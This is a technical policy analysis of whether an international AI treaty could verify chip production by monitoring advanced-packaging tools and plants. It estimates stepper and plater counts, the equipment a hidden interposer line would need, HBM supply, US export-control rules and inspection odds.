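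The main suppliers of plating machines for packaging are Lam Research and Applied Materials in the United States, Ebara in Japan, ASMPT in Singapore, and ACM Research, a Californian company with most of its operations in Shanghai. Tokyo Electron also sold them until 2018, when it passed that business to ASMPT. Lam and Applied Materials also make machines that plate the wiring inside chips, so even their total sales of plating machines wouldn't show how many went into packaging.

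There seems to be no public count of packaging platers, and the best substitute is a sum with assumed inputs. If suppliers sell $500 million to $1 billion worth a year at $3 million to $6 million each, they ship:

low: $500 million ÷ $6 million = 83 machines a year

high: $1,000 million ÷ $3 million = 333 machines a year

Over ten years, that is roughly 800 to 3,300 machines. None of the four inputs is a reported figure, so the result only suggests that there are hundreds or thousands of machines rather than dozens.

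Tracking the copper would not work because the amounts are too small. A six-layer wafer with 2 µm lines over half its area contains less than 4 grams, and the 16,000 wafers for Anthropic's Trainium2 cluster would need about 60 kilograms.

### What the sales figures allow

The public numbers for lithography are better, though none of them separates out packaging. Canon expected to sell 180 lithography machines of all kinds in 2022, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Catch ASML" Japan's Canon to Build New Semiconductor Equipment Factory*. That was 29 percent more than the year before, which implies sales of about 140 in 2021. Canon's *First Quarter 2026 Results* forecasts 238 for 2026 and attributes the growth mainly to memory-chip machines, although demand from packaging is also rising quickly.

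Canon is expanding to meet that demand. *Canon builds first fab in 20 years to chase back-end boom* (Fan, 2025) reports that the company completed a new lithography factory in July 2025, its first since 2004. A year later, in its second-quarter results, Canon (2026) still called more capacity at the Utsunomiya site an urgent need.

Nikon is much smaller in this part of the market. Its *Consolidated Financial and Business Data for the Third Quarter* (2026) appears to report sales of 18 i-line and similar machines in the year to March 2025 and to forecast sales of 21 for the following year. Both figures include refurbished machines.

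A rough range for the number of packaging machines starts from Canon's total sales. The low end assumes that Canon sold 180 machines a year from 2022 to 2026, and the high end assumes 238 a year. The two shares in the table are guesses.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Canon machines of all kinds, 2022–2026 | 900 | 1,190 |
| Share sold for packaging (assumed) | 10% | 30% |
| Canon packaging machines | 90 | 357 |
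| Canon's share of all packaging machines (assumed) | 50% | 25% |
| Packaging machines from all makers, 2022–2026 | 180 | 1,428 |

Canon's sales give a rough upper limit on the price of an i-line machine. Its integrated report (Canon, 2026) lists 2025 sales of ¥256.4 billion for optical equipment, which includes both chip and display lithography. If Canon sold 200 to 230 chip lithography machines that year, their average price was at most ¥1.1 billion to ¥1.3 billion, or about $7.4 million to $8.6 million. The true average is lower because part of the revenue came from display machines. An i-line machine probably costs less than the average because Canon's other chip machines, which use a 248-nanometre laser, are more expensive.

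At the high end, about 286 packaging machines would be sold each year. At $7.4 million each, that comes to $2.1 billion, more than the $1.7 billion Canon earned from all its optical equipment. Even at half that price, the market would exceed $1 billion a year, which seems too large for a business that ASML ignored until recently. A total of 200 to 800 machines over the five years seems more likely. Including machines sold between 2011 and 2021 could double that total.

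Better numbers exist but aren't public. TechInsights' *Scanner & Stepper shipments growth continues into 2026* (2026) explains that the firm's analysts estimate shipments for each type of machine by comparing company reports, information from suppliers and their own analysis. A monitor with legal authority could ask the makers for their delivery records, which would show where each new machine first went.

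### Many machines can print 2 µm, and few make HBM interposers

A monitor needs to decide which machines to count. There are probably between a few hundred and about two thousand lithography machines sold for packaging, plus mask aligners. Most of those with a projection lens can print 2 µm lines. Canon's standard model, K&S's best model and the new machines from ASML and Nikon can print finer lines.

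The i-line machines in chip factories can also print 2 µm lines, so a count of all capable machines has to include them. Canon alone has sold about a thousand lithography machines since 2022, and practically all of them can print lines that fine. Makers have been selling i-line machines since the 1980s, and several thousand are probably still making sensors, power chips, radio chips and other products unrelated to AI.

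Display factories also have lithography machines that could be used. These use similar light to print fine lines on large sheets of glass, and some can print lines of 2 µm or less. Nikon's figures appear to show that it sold 38 display lithography systems in the year to March 2025. A company would need to adapt such a machine to make interposers, but people running a hidden project might find it easier to explain than a packaging stepper.

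Far fewer machines make HBM interposers. ASML claims that the XT:260, at 270 wafers an hour, is up to four times as productive as existing machines. At a quarter of that speed, one older machine running continuously could expose all 12 patterns on each of the 16,000 wafers for Anthropic's Trainium2 cluster in about four months. A real factory would spread the work over several machines and stop for maintenance, and TSMC also makes organic interposers for other customers. Even so, the number of machines used for HBM worldwide is more likely in the tens than the hundreds.

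A monitor would therefore have to watch thousands of machines to find the few dozen that matter, and a hidden production line might add only one or two machines.

### Looking for a rarer machine

HBM interposers don't appear to need high resolution, so resolution doesn't help narrow the count of machines that could make them. Amazon's accelerators reportedly use 2 µm lines, which every machine in the optics table can print. Counting would be easier if the interposers needed the 0.8 µm option Canon has offered since December 2018, because far fewer factories need that option than need the standard lens.

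Another is a large exposure field. Canon (2021) introduced an option that exposes 52 by 68 millimetres at once, or 4.1 reticles, and Canon (2022) added one that joins four exposures into a field of 100 by 100 millimetres, or 11.7 reticles. These suit packages with many memory stacks. But each Trainium interposer appears to need only a little over 1.1 reticles, well within the standard field of 52 by 34 millimetres that Canon has sold since 2011. A large field saves time and avoids stitching, but an undeclared line could make small interposers without one.

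Panel machines are probably the easiest to count. Canon has sold its machine only since 2020, and Nikon received the first order for its own in 2026, so a registry that began now would miss few of them. They are also worth registering because they produce more per pass. But a project could avoid the registry by using wafers instead of panels.

Automatic inspection may be a better sign. Deca inspects every layer of every carrier with a camera, and a six-layer interposer with 2 µm gaps would be almost impossible to make profitably without doing so. A machine that finds 1 µm specks on polymer across a whole wafer has fewer uses than a stepper, but the lines that make network switches also need one. A government that cared little about profit could also skip this inspection, test finished interposers electrically and throw away the bad ones.

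### Spare parts, software and second-hand sales

A stepper needs new lamps, replacement parts and regular adjustment by trained engineers. If the maker provides these under a service contract, it knows where the machine is and roughly how much its owner uses it. A treaty could require makers to report when a machine is moved or its owner stops asking for service. Canon offers its steppers with software that follows GEM, an industry standard for sending a machine's data to the factory's central computer. This data could include the number of exposures, the field size and the recipe. An inspector at a declared plant could use it to check whether a machine had printed six fine layers on large interposers instead of three coarse ones on phone packages.

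These methods work much better for new machines than for old ones. GII describes refurbished machines as an important part of the market, with ASML itself refurbishing the PAS 5500. Independent dealers and engineers also trade and repair used equipment. When a chip factory closes or modernises, its i-line steppers can be resold several times, and the original maker may lose track of them. Service records can show that a machine is missing but not who has it.

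Plating machines would be even harder to track this way. They are mostly tanks, pumps, power supplies and robots, with no part as specialised as a projection lens, and a capable engineering company could build a slow one by itself. A slow machine might be enough for a small hidden production line.

### Polymers from a handful of suppliers

The photosensitive polyimide between the copper layers is more specialised than most of the equipment. Japanese companies such as Toray, Asahi Kasei and Fujifilm make much of it, and a factory can't easily switch products because it has to adjust the exposure, curing temperature and etching for each one. A monitor could ask those few companies to disclose who their customers are.

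The difficulty is that interposers would use relatively little of the liquid. Suppose a machine uses 10 millilitres for each coat, most of which spins off the wafer. A six-layer interposer needs about seven coats, so the 16,000 wafers for the Trainium2 cluster would take 1,120 litres. If TSMC processed 1.2 million phone wafers a year at Longtan, with four coats each, it would use 48,000 litres. The interposers would take a little over 2 percent as much as the phone packages, which is less than a factory's consumption might vary from year to year.

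Polymer sales would be more likely to reveal a hidden project if the buyer had no other reason to use polyimide. A supplier could report an order from an unknown company or from a plant with no declared packaging business, but a project inside an existing packaging plant would only add a few drums to the plant's usual order. Polyimide also has a limited shelf life, even in a freezer, so a hidden project couldn't stockpile it for as long as it could stockpile memory. If a monitor suspected a plant, stopping deliveries would therefore halt production within months, unless a domestic supplier could replace them.

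The photoresist used to pattern the copper is a weaker clue, because many companies make i-line resists, and chip, display and sensor factories all buy them. Only the thick, high-contrast grades for fine redistribution layers are at all distinctive.

### Export controls in 2026

Export controls on lithography mostly cover tools much finer than those used for packaging, so they don't give a monitor a ready-made list of the important machines. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate controls on goods with military uses, has long covered machines that use wavelengths shorter than 193 nanometres or produce features of 45 nanometres or less. It calculates feature size by multiplying the wavelength by a fixed k1 of 0.35 and dividing by the numerical aperture. The XT:260, the sharpest of the packaging machines, has a wavelength of 365 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 0.35,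 so its calculated feature size is 365 nanometres, about eight times the limit. The lithography controls that the Netherlands and Japan introduced in 2023 were aimed at immersion machines, which are also much finer than packaging tools.

ASML appears to have been free to market the XT:260 in China. gmt8press' *ASML showcases its first advanced packaging lithography tool with large field optics* (2025) reports that ASML showed the machine at the China International Import Expo in Shanghai in November 2025. Li's *ASML reframes its China strategy with advanced packaging debut of TWINSCAN XT:260* presents the launch as part of the company's China strategy. Exhibiting the machine doesn't prove that ASML has a licence to deliver it or doesn't need one.

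US rules go further. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that in 2024 the Commerce Department added China-wide controls on advanced-packaging equipment and on some tools used for both old and new chips. The department also extended US jurisdiction to more equipment made abroad with American technology. These changes could affect platers from Lam and Applied Materials and steppers from Onto and Veeco. The report doesn't list the packaging machines covered, and a rule specific to silicon vias or chip stacking might not cover a basic copper plater. The US largely exempted Japanese and Dutch exporters from the extended jurisdiction because their governments have their own controls, so the extension probably has little effect on Canon.

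Much of the US export control system depends on who the buyer is. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled items to companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which has included SMEE since 2022. The listing makes it harder for SMEE to buy American parts, but it doesn't prevent Chinese packaging companies from buying SMEE's steppers. The Congressional Research Service also says that the slow process of writing new controls can give Chinese companies time to stockpile equipment, and that US officials have had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China. Machines delivered before 2024 are already in Chinese factories.

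Politicians may tighten the export rules again, but the current debate is about immersion machines. In October 2026, Bits&Chips, the Dutch trade magazine that Raaijmakers founded, reported a call for a blanket ban on exporting them to China, which would not cover i-line steppers. GII expects export controls to open the market for older chips and packaging to regional makers, so if governments did restrict i-line steppers, SMEE would probably sell more of them in China. The delivery records in Japan, the Netherlands and the United States would then cover fewer of these steppers.

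## How many tools a hidden interposer line would need

Gaps in the delivery records matter only if the missing machines could make a significant number of interposers. A monitor can check this by assuming an annual output and calculating how many tools it would require. Suppose an undeclared line supplies 100,000 accelerators a year, each with two reticle-sized organic interposers and four HBM3E stacks, much like Trainium3. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes to a dataset on AI chip components, puts Amazon's Trainium2 volume in 2025 at about 1.1 million chips, so the line's yearly output would equal about five weeks of Amazon's production.

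### Four thousand wafers

A standard approximation gives the number of rectangular pieces that fit on a round wafer:

pieces per wafer = π × d² ÷ (4 × A) − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

Here d is the usable diameter and A is the area of one piece. The first term is the wafer's usable area divided by the area of a piece, and the second subtracts the pieces that the round edge cuts off. If the outer 3 mm of a 300 mm wafer is unusable, as Epoch AI assumes for processor wafers, 57 interposers of 858 square millimetres fit.

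Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Adds Advanced Packaging Capacity to Meet Nvidia Demands* (2023) gives a similar number, about 60 of Nvidia's A100 or H100 processors per wafer. That appears to be a count of bare processor dies, which are almost reticle-sized, because the complete packages have larger interposers with room for memory.

With six layers and the 98.3 percent yield per layer assumed earlier, about 51 of the 57 interposers on each wafer would work. If we round that down to 50, making the 200,000 interposers would take 4,000 wafers a year. Trainium's own interposers seem to be slightly larger than one reticle and would take 10 to 20 percent more wafers.

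This estimate ignores interposers lost while chips are being attached to them. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of CoWoS-S packages survive packaging. It counts Trainium among them, although SemiAnalysis describes Trainium's interposer as organic. Losses of that size would add at most about 5 percent to the number of wafers.

The undeclared line's 4,000 wafers would be less than 1 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for chips shipped in 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* puts at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.

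### Hours on the machines

The Amkor process described by Semiconductor Engineering uses two exposures per layer, each printing one pattern across a whole wafer. At that rate, six layers need 12 exposures per wafer, or 48,000 for the year.

Canon doesn't list an hourly throughput for its packaging steppers, but ASML's claims for the XT:260 imply about 68 wafers an hour for an existing machine. At a more cautious 50 an hour, the work takes 960 hours, or 40 days nonstop. If a stepper runs productively for 70 percent of the year, or about 6,130 hours, the line needs 16 percent of one machine's time. An XT:260 at its rated 270 wafers an hour would finish in about a week.

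ACM Research's *ecp for advanced packaging* lists a machine that plates copper pillars on 30 wafers an hour. According to Silicon Semiconductor, the equipment maker Atotech claims 50 an hour for its pillar plater. Both are manufacturers' figures for plating pillars rather than wires, so they need checking against the time that wires take.

ACM's machine has 16 to 20 plating chambers, shared among copper, nickel and tin-silver. A 2 µm copper layer takes about nine minutes at the current density used earlier. If handling adds five minutes and eight chambers hold copper, the machine can plate 34 wafers an hour, so 30 an hour is a reasonable assumption for wires too.

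One plating forms both the vias and the lines in a layer, so six layers need six platings. That makes 24,000 platings a year, which take 800 hours, or 13 percent of one plating machine's time. The contacts on the top and bottom of the interposer would add a few more passes through both machines.

### Poorer yields and slower machines

A new production line would probably have a lower yield. At 20 percent, each wafer would produce about 11 good interposers instead of 50. With six layers, that yield would mean that almost a quarter of the interposers failed at each layer.

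The machines might also run much more slowly than assumed:

- ASML gives its rate for a dose of 340 millijoules per square centimetre, which it describes as high, but Canon uses about three times as much in its own throughput comparison for thick resist. If exposure time sets the pace, a machine that manages 68 wafers an hour at ASML's dose would manage only 23 at Canon's.
- A small exposure field takes more shots. Chip Scale Review (2024) describes a 52 by 44 mm interposer that engineers had to stitch together from two fields because their stepper could expose only 44 by 26.7 mm at once. Canon's standard field, by contrast, covers two reticle-sized interposers in one shot.
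- Measuring where dies have shifted can take as long as the exposure itself, according to an equipment maker quoted in Thomasnet's *New JetStep Lithography Systems are Suitable for Advanced Packaging Processes*. This mainly affects chip-first lines.

Cutting both machines' throughput to a third, or about 17 exposures and 10 platings an hour, allows for most of these problems.

HBM4 would need more layers. The table assumes nine, with the same yield per layer as before, which is optimistic because upper layers probably yield less. The rows that combine several problems keep the total yield across all nine layers at 20 percent.

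| Case | Wafers a year | Stepper hours | Steppers needed | Plater hours | Platers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, 100,000 accelerators | 4,000 | 960 | 0.16 | 800 | 0.13 |
| 20% yield | 17,500 | 4,200 | 0.7 | 3,500 | 0.6 |
| A third of the throughput | 4,000 | 2,900 | 0.5 | 2,400 | 0.4 |
| Nine layers for HBM4 | 4,200 | 1,500 | 0.25 | 1,300 | 0.2 |
| All three problems together | 17,500 | 18,900 | 3.1 | 15,800 | 2.6 |
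| One million accelerators, starting case | 40,000 | 9,600 | 1.6 | 8,000 | 1.3 |
| One million accelerators, all three problems | 175,000 | 189,500 | 31 | 157,900 | 26 |

A line for 100,000 accelerators needs one stepper and one plater. If several things go wrong at once, four steppers and three platers would be enough. A million accelerators, close to Amazon's Trainium2 volume for 2025, would take two of each in the starting case. Only a very large project with very poor results would need dozens of tools.

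### One stepper in a thousand

Annual machine sales give a sense of scale for these numbers. MarketPublishers estimates 2025 sales of packaging lithography machines at $265 million. At an assumed $3 million to $7 million each, that is about 40 to 90 machines a year, in the lower half of the range estimated earlier from Canon's sales. The market report *Global Advanced Packaging Electrochemical Deposition* estimates the 2024 market for packaging platers at $543 million. At $3 million to $6 million each, that would be 90 to 180 machines. Both are rough estimates of sales, not counts of machines in use.

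Based on these sales, there could be about 1,000 packaging steppers worldwide. If so, a monitor who accounted for 99 percent of them would still miss ten. In the starting case, ten steppers could print the interposers for 6.4 million accelerators a year. With all three problems combined, they could still print enough for about 320,000.

To rule out an undeclared line for 100,000 accelerators, the monitor would have to find every stepper in the starting case and all but three in the worst case, so its count would have to be at least 99.7 percent complete. The count would also have to include the i-line machines in chip factories, probably several thousand more.

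A hidden line needs both steppers and platers, so a complete count of either would in principle be enough to detect it. But platers are probably about as numerous as steppers and are easier to build.

A monitor who found a missing stepper also couldn't infer much about the size of the project. Every line needs at least one stepper, and in the starting case a single stepper could serve anywhere from a few thousand accelerators to about 640,000.

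### The other machines

Besides steppers and platers, a line that makes finished accelerators needs tools to inspect the wiring, release the carriers, attach the chips and test the packages. The next table estimates how many of these tools the starting case needs. All the hourly rates are assumptions, chosen to be fairly slow, and each tool again runs for 70 percent of the year.

| Step | Work a year | Assumed rate per hour | Machines needed |
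|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting every layer | 24,000 wafer inspections | 10 | 0.4 |
| Releasing carriers | 4,000 wafers | 10 | 0.1 |
| Attaching processors and memory | 600,000 chips | 100 | 1.0 |
| Testing finished accelerators | 100,000 accelerators | 3 | 5.4 |

Testing is the only one of these steps that clearly needs more machines than lithography, and that result assumes each accelerator takes 20 minutes to test. If the test took five minutes, two testers would be enough. Manufacturers test other large processors in much the same way, so a few extra testers would be weak evidence of AI chips.

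The combination of tools is more distinctive than any single machine. A plant with fine lithography, carrier release, inspection of every layer and fine-pitch chip attachment could plausibly make HBM interposers, but a contractor that uses a chip-last process to package network switches has the same combination.

Cost doesn't help much either. Tom's Hardware's *ASML launches revolutionary lithography scanner for advanced 3D chip packaging* (2025) says that TSMC's plants for CoWoS and chip stacking usually cost more than $3 billion, but those plants serve much of the world's AI industry. If the undeclared line needed 20 machines at an average of $3 million each, its equipment would cost $60 million. Clean rooms and development would add to that, but the total would still be small for a government.

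### Time and experience

Getting a production line to work takes much longer than the machine hours involved. Epoch AI assumes CoWoS packaging takes six to ten weeks. At eight weeks, a team that waited for finished packages before making its next change would get only six or seven attempts a year. It could learn faster by testing partly built interposers, but it would find problems with chip attachment only at the end.

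Even experienced companies need this time. Amkor took about two years to go from a qualified process to volume production, and Marvell reportedly needed outside help with Trainium2's interposer. Epoch AI says that TSMC's CoWoS-L also had lower yields at first, and that a change to the masks fixed the problem in late 2024.

Learning the process barely affects the number of tools a line needs. Even at 20 percent yield in its first year, a line supplying 100,000 accelerators would need only one stepper. The time spent learning gives a monitor longer to find the project. The engineers may also be easier to trace than the machines, since few companies have attached HBM in volume. But a project based at one of those companies would already have the staff and the process.

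### Processors and memory

The chips leave more evidence than any of the tools. To make 100,000 accelerators, the line needs 200,000 processor dies and 400,000 HBM stacks with matching interfaces, and extra interposers can't make up for a shortage of either.

The processor dies are too small a share of advanced chip production to stand out. If each measures about 695 square millimetres, as Marvell's figures suggest for Trainium2, about 73 fit on a wafer. Epoch AI gives typical yields of 50 to 85 percent for advanced processes, so the project would need roughly 3,200 to 5,500 processor wafers. That is about 0.1 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's 3- and 5-nanometre wafers in 2025, most of which go into phones and other products.

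Advanced processors are easier to trace than steppers because so few factories can supply them. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below. A factory also has to make a set of masks for each processor design, so it knows which design it is producing and who ordered it. A stepper's manufacturer may not know what a customer is printing.

HBM is even more distinctive, because only three companies make it and nearly all of it goes into AI accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon accounted for about 6 percent of the HBM market by value in 2025, mostly for Trainium2 chips with 96 gigabytes each. Scaling that estimate to 100,000 accelerators with 144 gigabytes each gives about 0.8 percent of the world's supply.

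Sales figures have already given outsiders signs of one large diversion. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not attribute about 36 percent of the HBM market, worth $2.65 billion, to the four big US chip designers. The unexplained share fell to 15 percent in the next quarter. This pattern fits reports that Chinese companies stockpiled memory before US export controls took effect in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China that month.

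A diversion of 400,000 stacks would be far too small to see this way, because the errors in Epoch AI's quarterly estimates are larger than that. A monitor with the three makers' complete delivery records could still detect it by comparing the stacks shipped with the accelerators declared.

This method fails for memory that left the factory years ago. The line's 400,000 stacks would be about 3 percent of the 13 million that AI Frontiers estimates Chinese firms have stockpiled. Epoch AI thinks the stacks shipped in December 2024 were mostly 16-gigabyte HBM2E, so an accelerator with four of them would have 64 gigabytes, less than half as much as Trainium3. If a project accepted that limit, the processor dies would be the only major component that still had to come from a factory the monitor could watch.

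## Monitoring companies instead of tools: the US foundry rule and treaty proposals

A single stepper could print the wiring for 100,000 accelerators a year, so a monitor that relied on counting machines would need an almost perfect count. It could instead watch the companies that package chips. The United States already does something similar. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the foundry due diligence rule. The rule uses packaging as a checkpoint, though its purpose is to keep AI chips from China, not to enforce a treaty.

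### The gap between the die and the package

US export controls restrict chips above certain performance limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that chip factories had trouble applying those limits because they make dies to customers' designs and may not know how the finished products will perform. In 2023, BIS had told factories to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. A customer could get around this by ordering a die just under that transistor count and paying a packaging contractor to build it into a more powerful product.

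Suppose a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre. A die of 450 square millimetres then has 45 billion transistors, which raises no suspicion. If a contractor packages two of these dies together with HBM, the product has 90 billion, but the factory that made the dies has seen only the count for a single die.

Customers could also lie about who the chips were for. In the best-known case, the Chinese design firm Sophgo ordered about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), John Moolenaar, described the case in a letter to BIS, writing that Huawei obtained millions of dies for its Ascend accelerators this way in 2023 and 2024.

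### How a packager lifts the presumption

The rule reverses the burden of proof. Chip factories and OSATs have to presume that a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below is a restricted data-centre chip, and they need a licence to send it anywhere in the world. As CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* notes, this applies even to chips that aren't otherwise controlled, so it includes most recent phone processors. The original rule gave companies three ways to overcome the presumption:

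1. The designer is on BIS's approved list, or is "authorized", which means it has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries and agrees to supply information about itself.
2. The factory packages the die itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and attests that the finished package is within the limits.
3. An approved OSAT packages the die and makes the same attestation.

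The main limit is 30 billion transistors, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion and then 40 billion in later years. The law firm WSGR words the test differently but also presents the transistor count and the absence of HBM as alternatives. A package with fewer than 30 billion transistors can therefore overcome the presumption even if it contains HBM.

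The transistor count covers all the dies in the package, so a contractor that joined two dies of 25 billion transistors each would have to report 50 billion, and the presumption would stand. An attestation removes only the presumption, so a chip that exceeds the ordinary performance limits is still restricted, whatever its transistor count.

BIS chose process and transistor count as measures because companies can check them. A foundry knows which process it used and can work out the transistor count with the OSAT. Performance is harder to judge from a design file, which some contracts don't allow the foundry to see.

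### Organic and silicon interposers get the same treatment

The tests concern the manufacturing process, the transistor count, the presence of HBM, and who packages the chip and where. None of them depends on the interposer, according to BIS's explanation of the rule. A processor with HBM on CoWoS-R should therefore face the same tests as one on CoWoS-S, and switching from silicon to organic wiring would not help anyone evade them.

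A treaty could copy this approach and define an AI package by what it contains. The definition would still work if manufacturers moved to SPHBM4 and stopped using interposers. It would have a small gap for accelerators without HBM, such as TSMC's proposed design, which connects 16 or 32 ordinary memory chips to processors through InFO wiring. Under the US rule, such a package would qualify for the higher transistor limits, but a large processor would exceed those too.

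### Twenty-four approved packagers

BIS initially approved 24 OSATs, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Amkor, nepes, and the parent company of ASE and SPIL. Others, such as Ardentec and Doosan Tesna, mainly test chips, so approval doesn't reliably indicate that a company can make an HBM interposer.

The rule's list of approved OSATs consists of companies the US government trusts. BIS looked for OSATs that already worked on advanced logic chips, and several agencies then vetted them. A committee decides on new applicants. It considers their compliance record, business relationships and ability to prevent diversion, and whether officials should visit first. Companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there can't apply, because BIS thinks they could be pressured to give factories false information.

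The list therefore covers four of the five companies with the best evidence of 2 µm organic wiring in production. It leaves out the fifth, JCET, which makes sense for export control. A treaty that included China would have to cover JCET, because a Chinese contractor close to stockpiled memory is one of the first places a monitor would want to inspect.

Chip factories, not packagers, file the regular reports. Every quarter, a factory tells BIS the names and quantities of the restricted or presumed-restricted chips it made for authorized designers. It also submits a vetting form for each designer. Warning signs on the form include a freight company listed as the final destination and a customer who seems to be paying too much. BIS says it made the factories responsible for reporting because so few of them can make such chips. It can require reports from OSATs if it has concerns about them,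 but the rule doesn't routinely require them to report how many HBM stacks they receive or how many packages they ship.

### What changed in 2026

For much of 2025 and 2026, it was unclear whether the foundry rule was fully in force. Its worldwide licence requirement depended on another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Moolenaar warned that factories could read this as permission to ignore the foundry rule too, though as far as his committee knew, TSMC and others were still following it.

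BIS acted as if the rule still applied. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for the approved list from 13 April to 31 December 2026. Applicants can then count as authorized for 180 days while BIS considers their cases. In May 2026, BIS also confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they are located, according to National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). But that guidance concerned an older 2023 requirement and didn't settle the question about factories.

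In November, BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and gave the foundry controls their own legal basis. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that factories and OSATs now need a licence to send a restricted data-centre chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. Israeli designers, for example, can't qualify as authorized, so they need BIS's approval.

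The new rule also limits when a packager's attestation can overcome the presumption. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it no longer does so for designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in China and many other countries that already faced licence requirements, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Such designers generally have to be approved or authorized themselves. For designers elsewhere, an approved OSAT can still attest to what is in the package.

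The Korean newspaper ETNews calls the approved-OSAT route a fast track. Its article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the change as a way to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries, and reports concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers. TSMC has reportedly put some shipments on hold while it checks whether they comply, but this account, from *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), is third-hand, and TSMC hasn't confirmed it.

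The change shows a limit of packaging as a checkpoint. A packager can count dies and memory stacks, but it is no better placed than the factory to find out who owns a customer in Singapore or where the finished accelerators will end up. BIS now vets the designers it trusts least instead of relying on the packager.

### Controls on the memory itself

BIS had already restricted HBM separately in December 2024, through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The controls apply to the memory stacks themselves, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains, so a stack shipped on its own can need a licence before anyone has chosen a processor or an interposer for it.

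The test is memory bandwidth density, which is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area. The control covers memory with more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack delivers 819 gigabytes per second from about 121 square millimetres:

819 ÷ 121 = 6.8 GB/s per mm²

To get below the threshold, a stack of that size would have to be limited to 242 gigabytes per second, less than a third of its standard bandwidth. Ordinary graphics memory has a density of around 0.4. The test applies whether or not the memory follows a JEDEC standard, so it would also cover a non-standard stack with fewer, faster data lines.

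Once the memory is inside an accelerator, it generally falls under the controls on the accelerator. BIS has begun to use bandwidth in those controls too. In January 2026, it stopped presuming it would refuse licence applications for China and began to consider them case by case if the accelerator was below limits on processing performance and had less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of total DRAM bandwidth (BIS, 2026). Trainium3, at 4,900, would meet the memory condition and Nvidia's B300, at 8,000, would not, whatever kind of interposer they used.

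These controls can't recover memory that has already been delivered, and they don't apply to HBM that a Chinese company makes and uses in China. The most useful part for a treaty is probably the definition, because memory makers could use it to determine which products to report.

### What the treaty proposals would monitor

Researchers' proposals for verifying an AI agreement give packaging much less attention than factories and data centres. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a chain of custody. A packaging plant would be one link in that chain because it receives dies and memory and ships accelerators.

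*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on chips after they have been made. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. None of the six is a routine inspection of packaging plants, although a whistleblower could reveal a hidden plant.

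The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, goes further by including packaging among the production steps to monitor.

None of these proposals appears to discuss RDL interposers or specify which packaging lines a monitor should inspect. MIRI's broad wording would cover a line that put HBM on organic interposers, but inspectors would still need a list of plants to visit. A list based on today's silicon-interposer and CoWoS plants could leave out contractors such as SPIL and JCET.

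### Finding undeclared work in a declared plant

If a plant is on the monitor's list, inspectors can visit it. When they choose n different plants at random from a list of M, the chance that they visit a particular one is:

chance of a visit = n ÷ M

With 20 visits a year among 100 plants, each plant has a 20 percent chance of a visit in any year. If inspectors who visit a plant doing undeclared work recognise it half the time, the chance of catching it is 10 percent a year, or 41 percent over five years.

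The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar problem, because many ordinary chemical plants could make ingredients for weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, normally plans 241 industry inspections a year. Of these, 169 are at "other chemical production facilities", plants that make large quantities of organic chemicals not on the convention's control lists. More than 4,000 such plants are open to inspection, so each has on average about a 4 percent chance of a visit in a given year. The odds vary because the OPCW gives some plants more weight than others and the convention limits the number of visits per country.

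The next table compares the OPCW's programme with three possible lists of packaging plants. The numbers of packaging plants and visits are assumptions.

| List | Plants | Visits a year | Chance of a visit in a year | Chance of detection over five years, if half of visits succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants of companies with proven 2 µm organic wiring | 20 | 20 | 100% | 97% |
| Most plants that package advanced chips | 100 | 20 | 20% | 41% |
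| Every packaging plant with a suitable stepper | 400 | 20 | 5% | 12% |
| OPCW, other chemical production facilities | Over 4,000 | 169 | About 4% | About 10% |

A monitor with a short list of plants could visit each one every year or even station inspectors there permanently. Adding every plant with a suitable stepper would make the list more complete but reduce each plant's chance of being inspected to about that of a chemical plant. It would be better to visit the most capable plants often and a few of the others at random.

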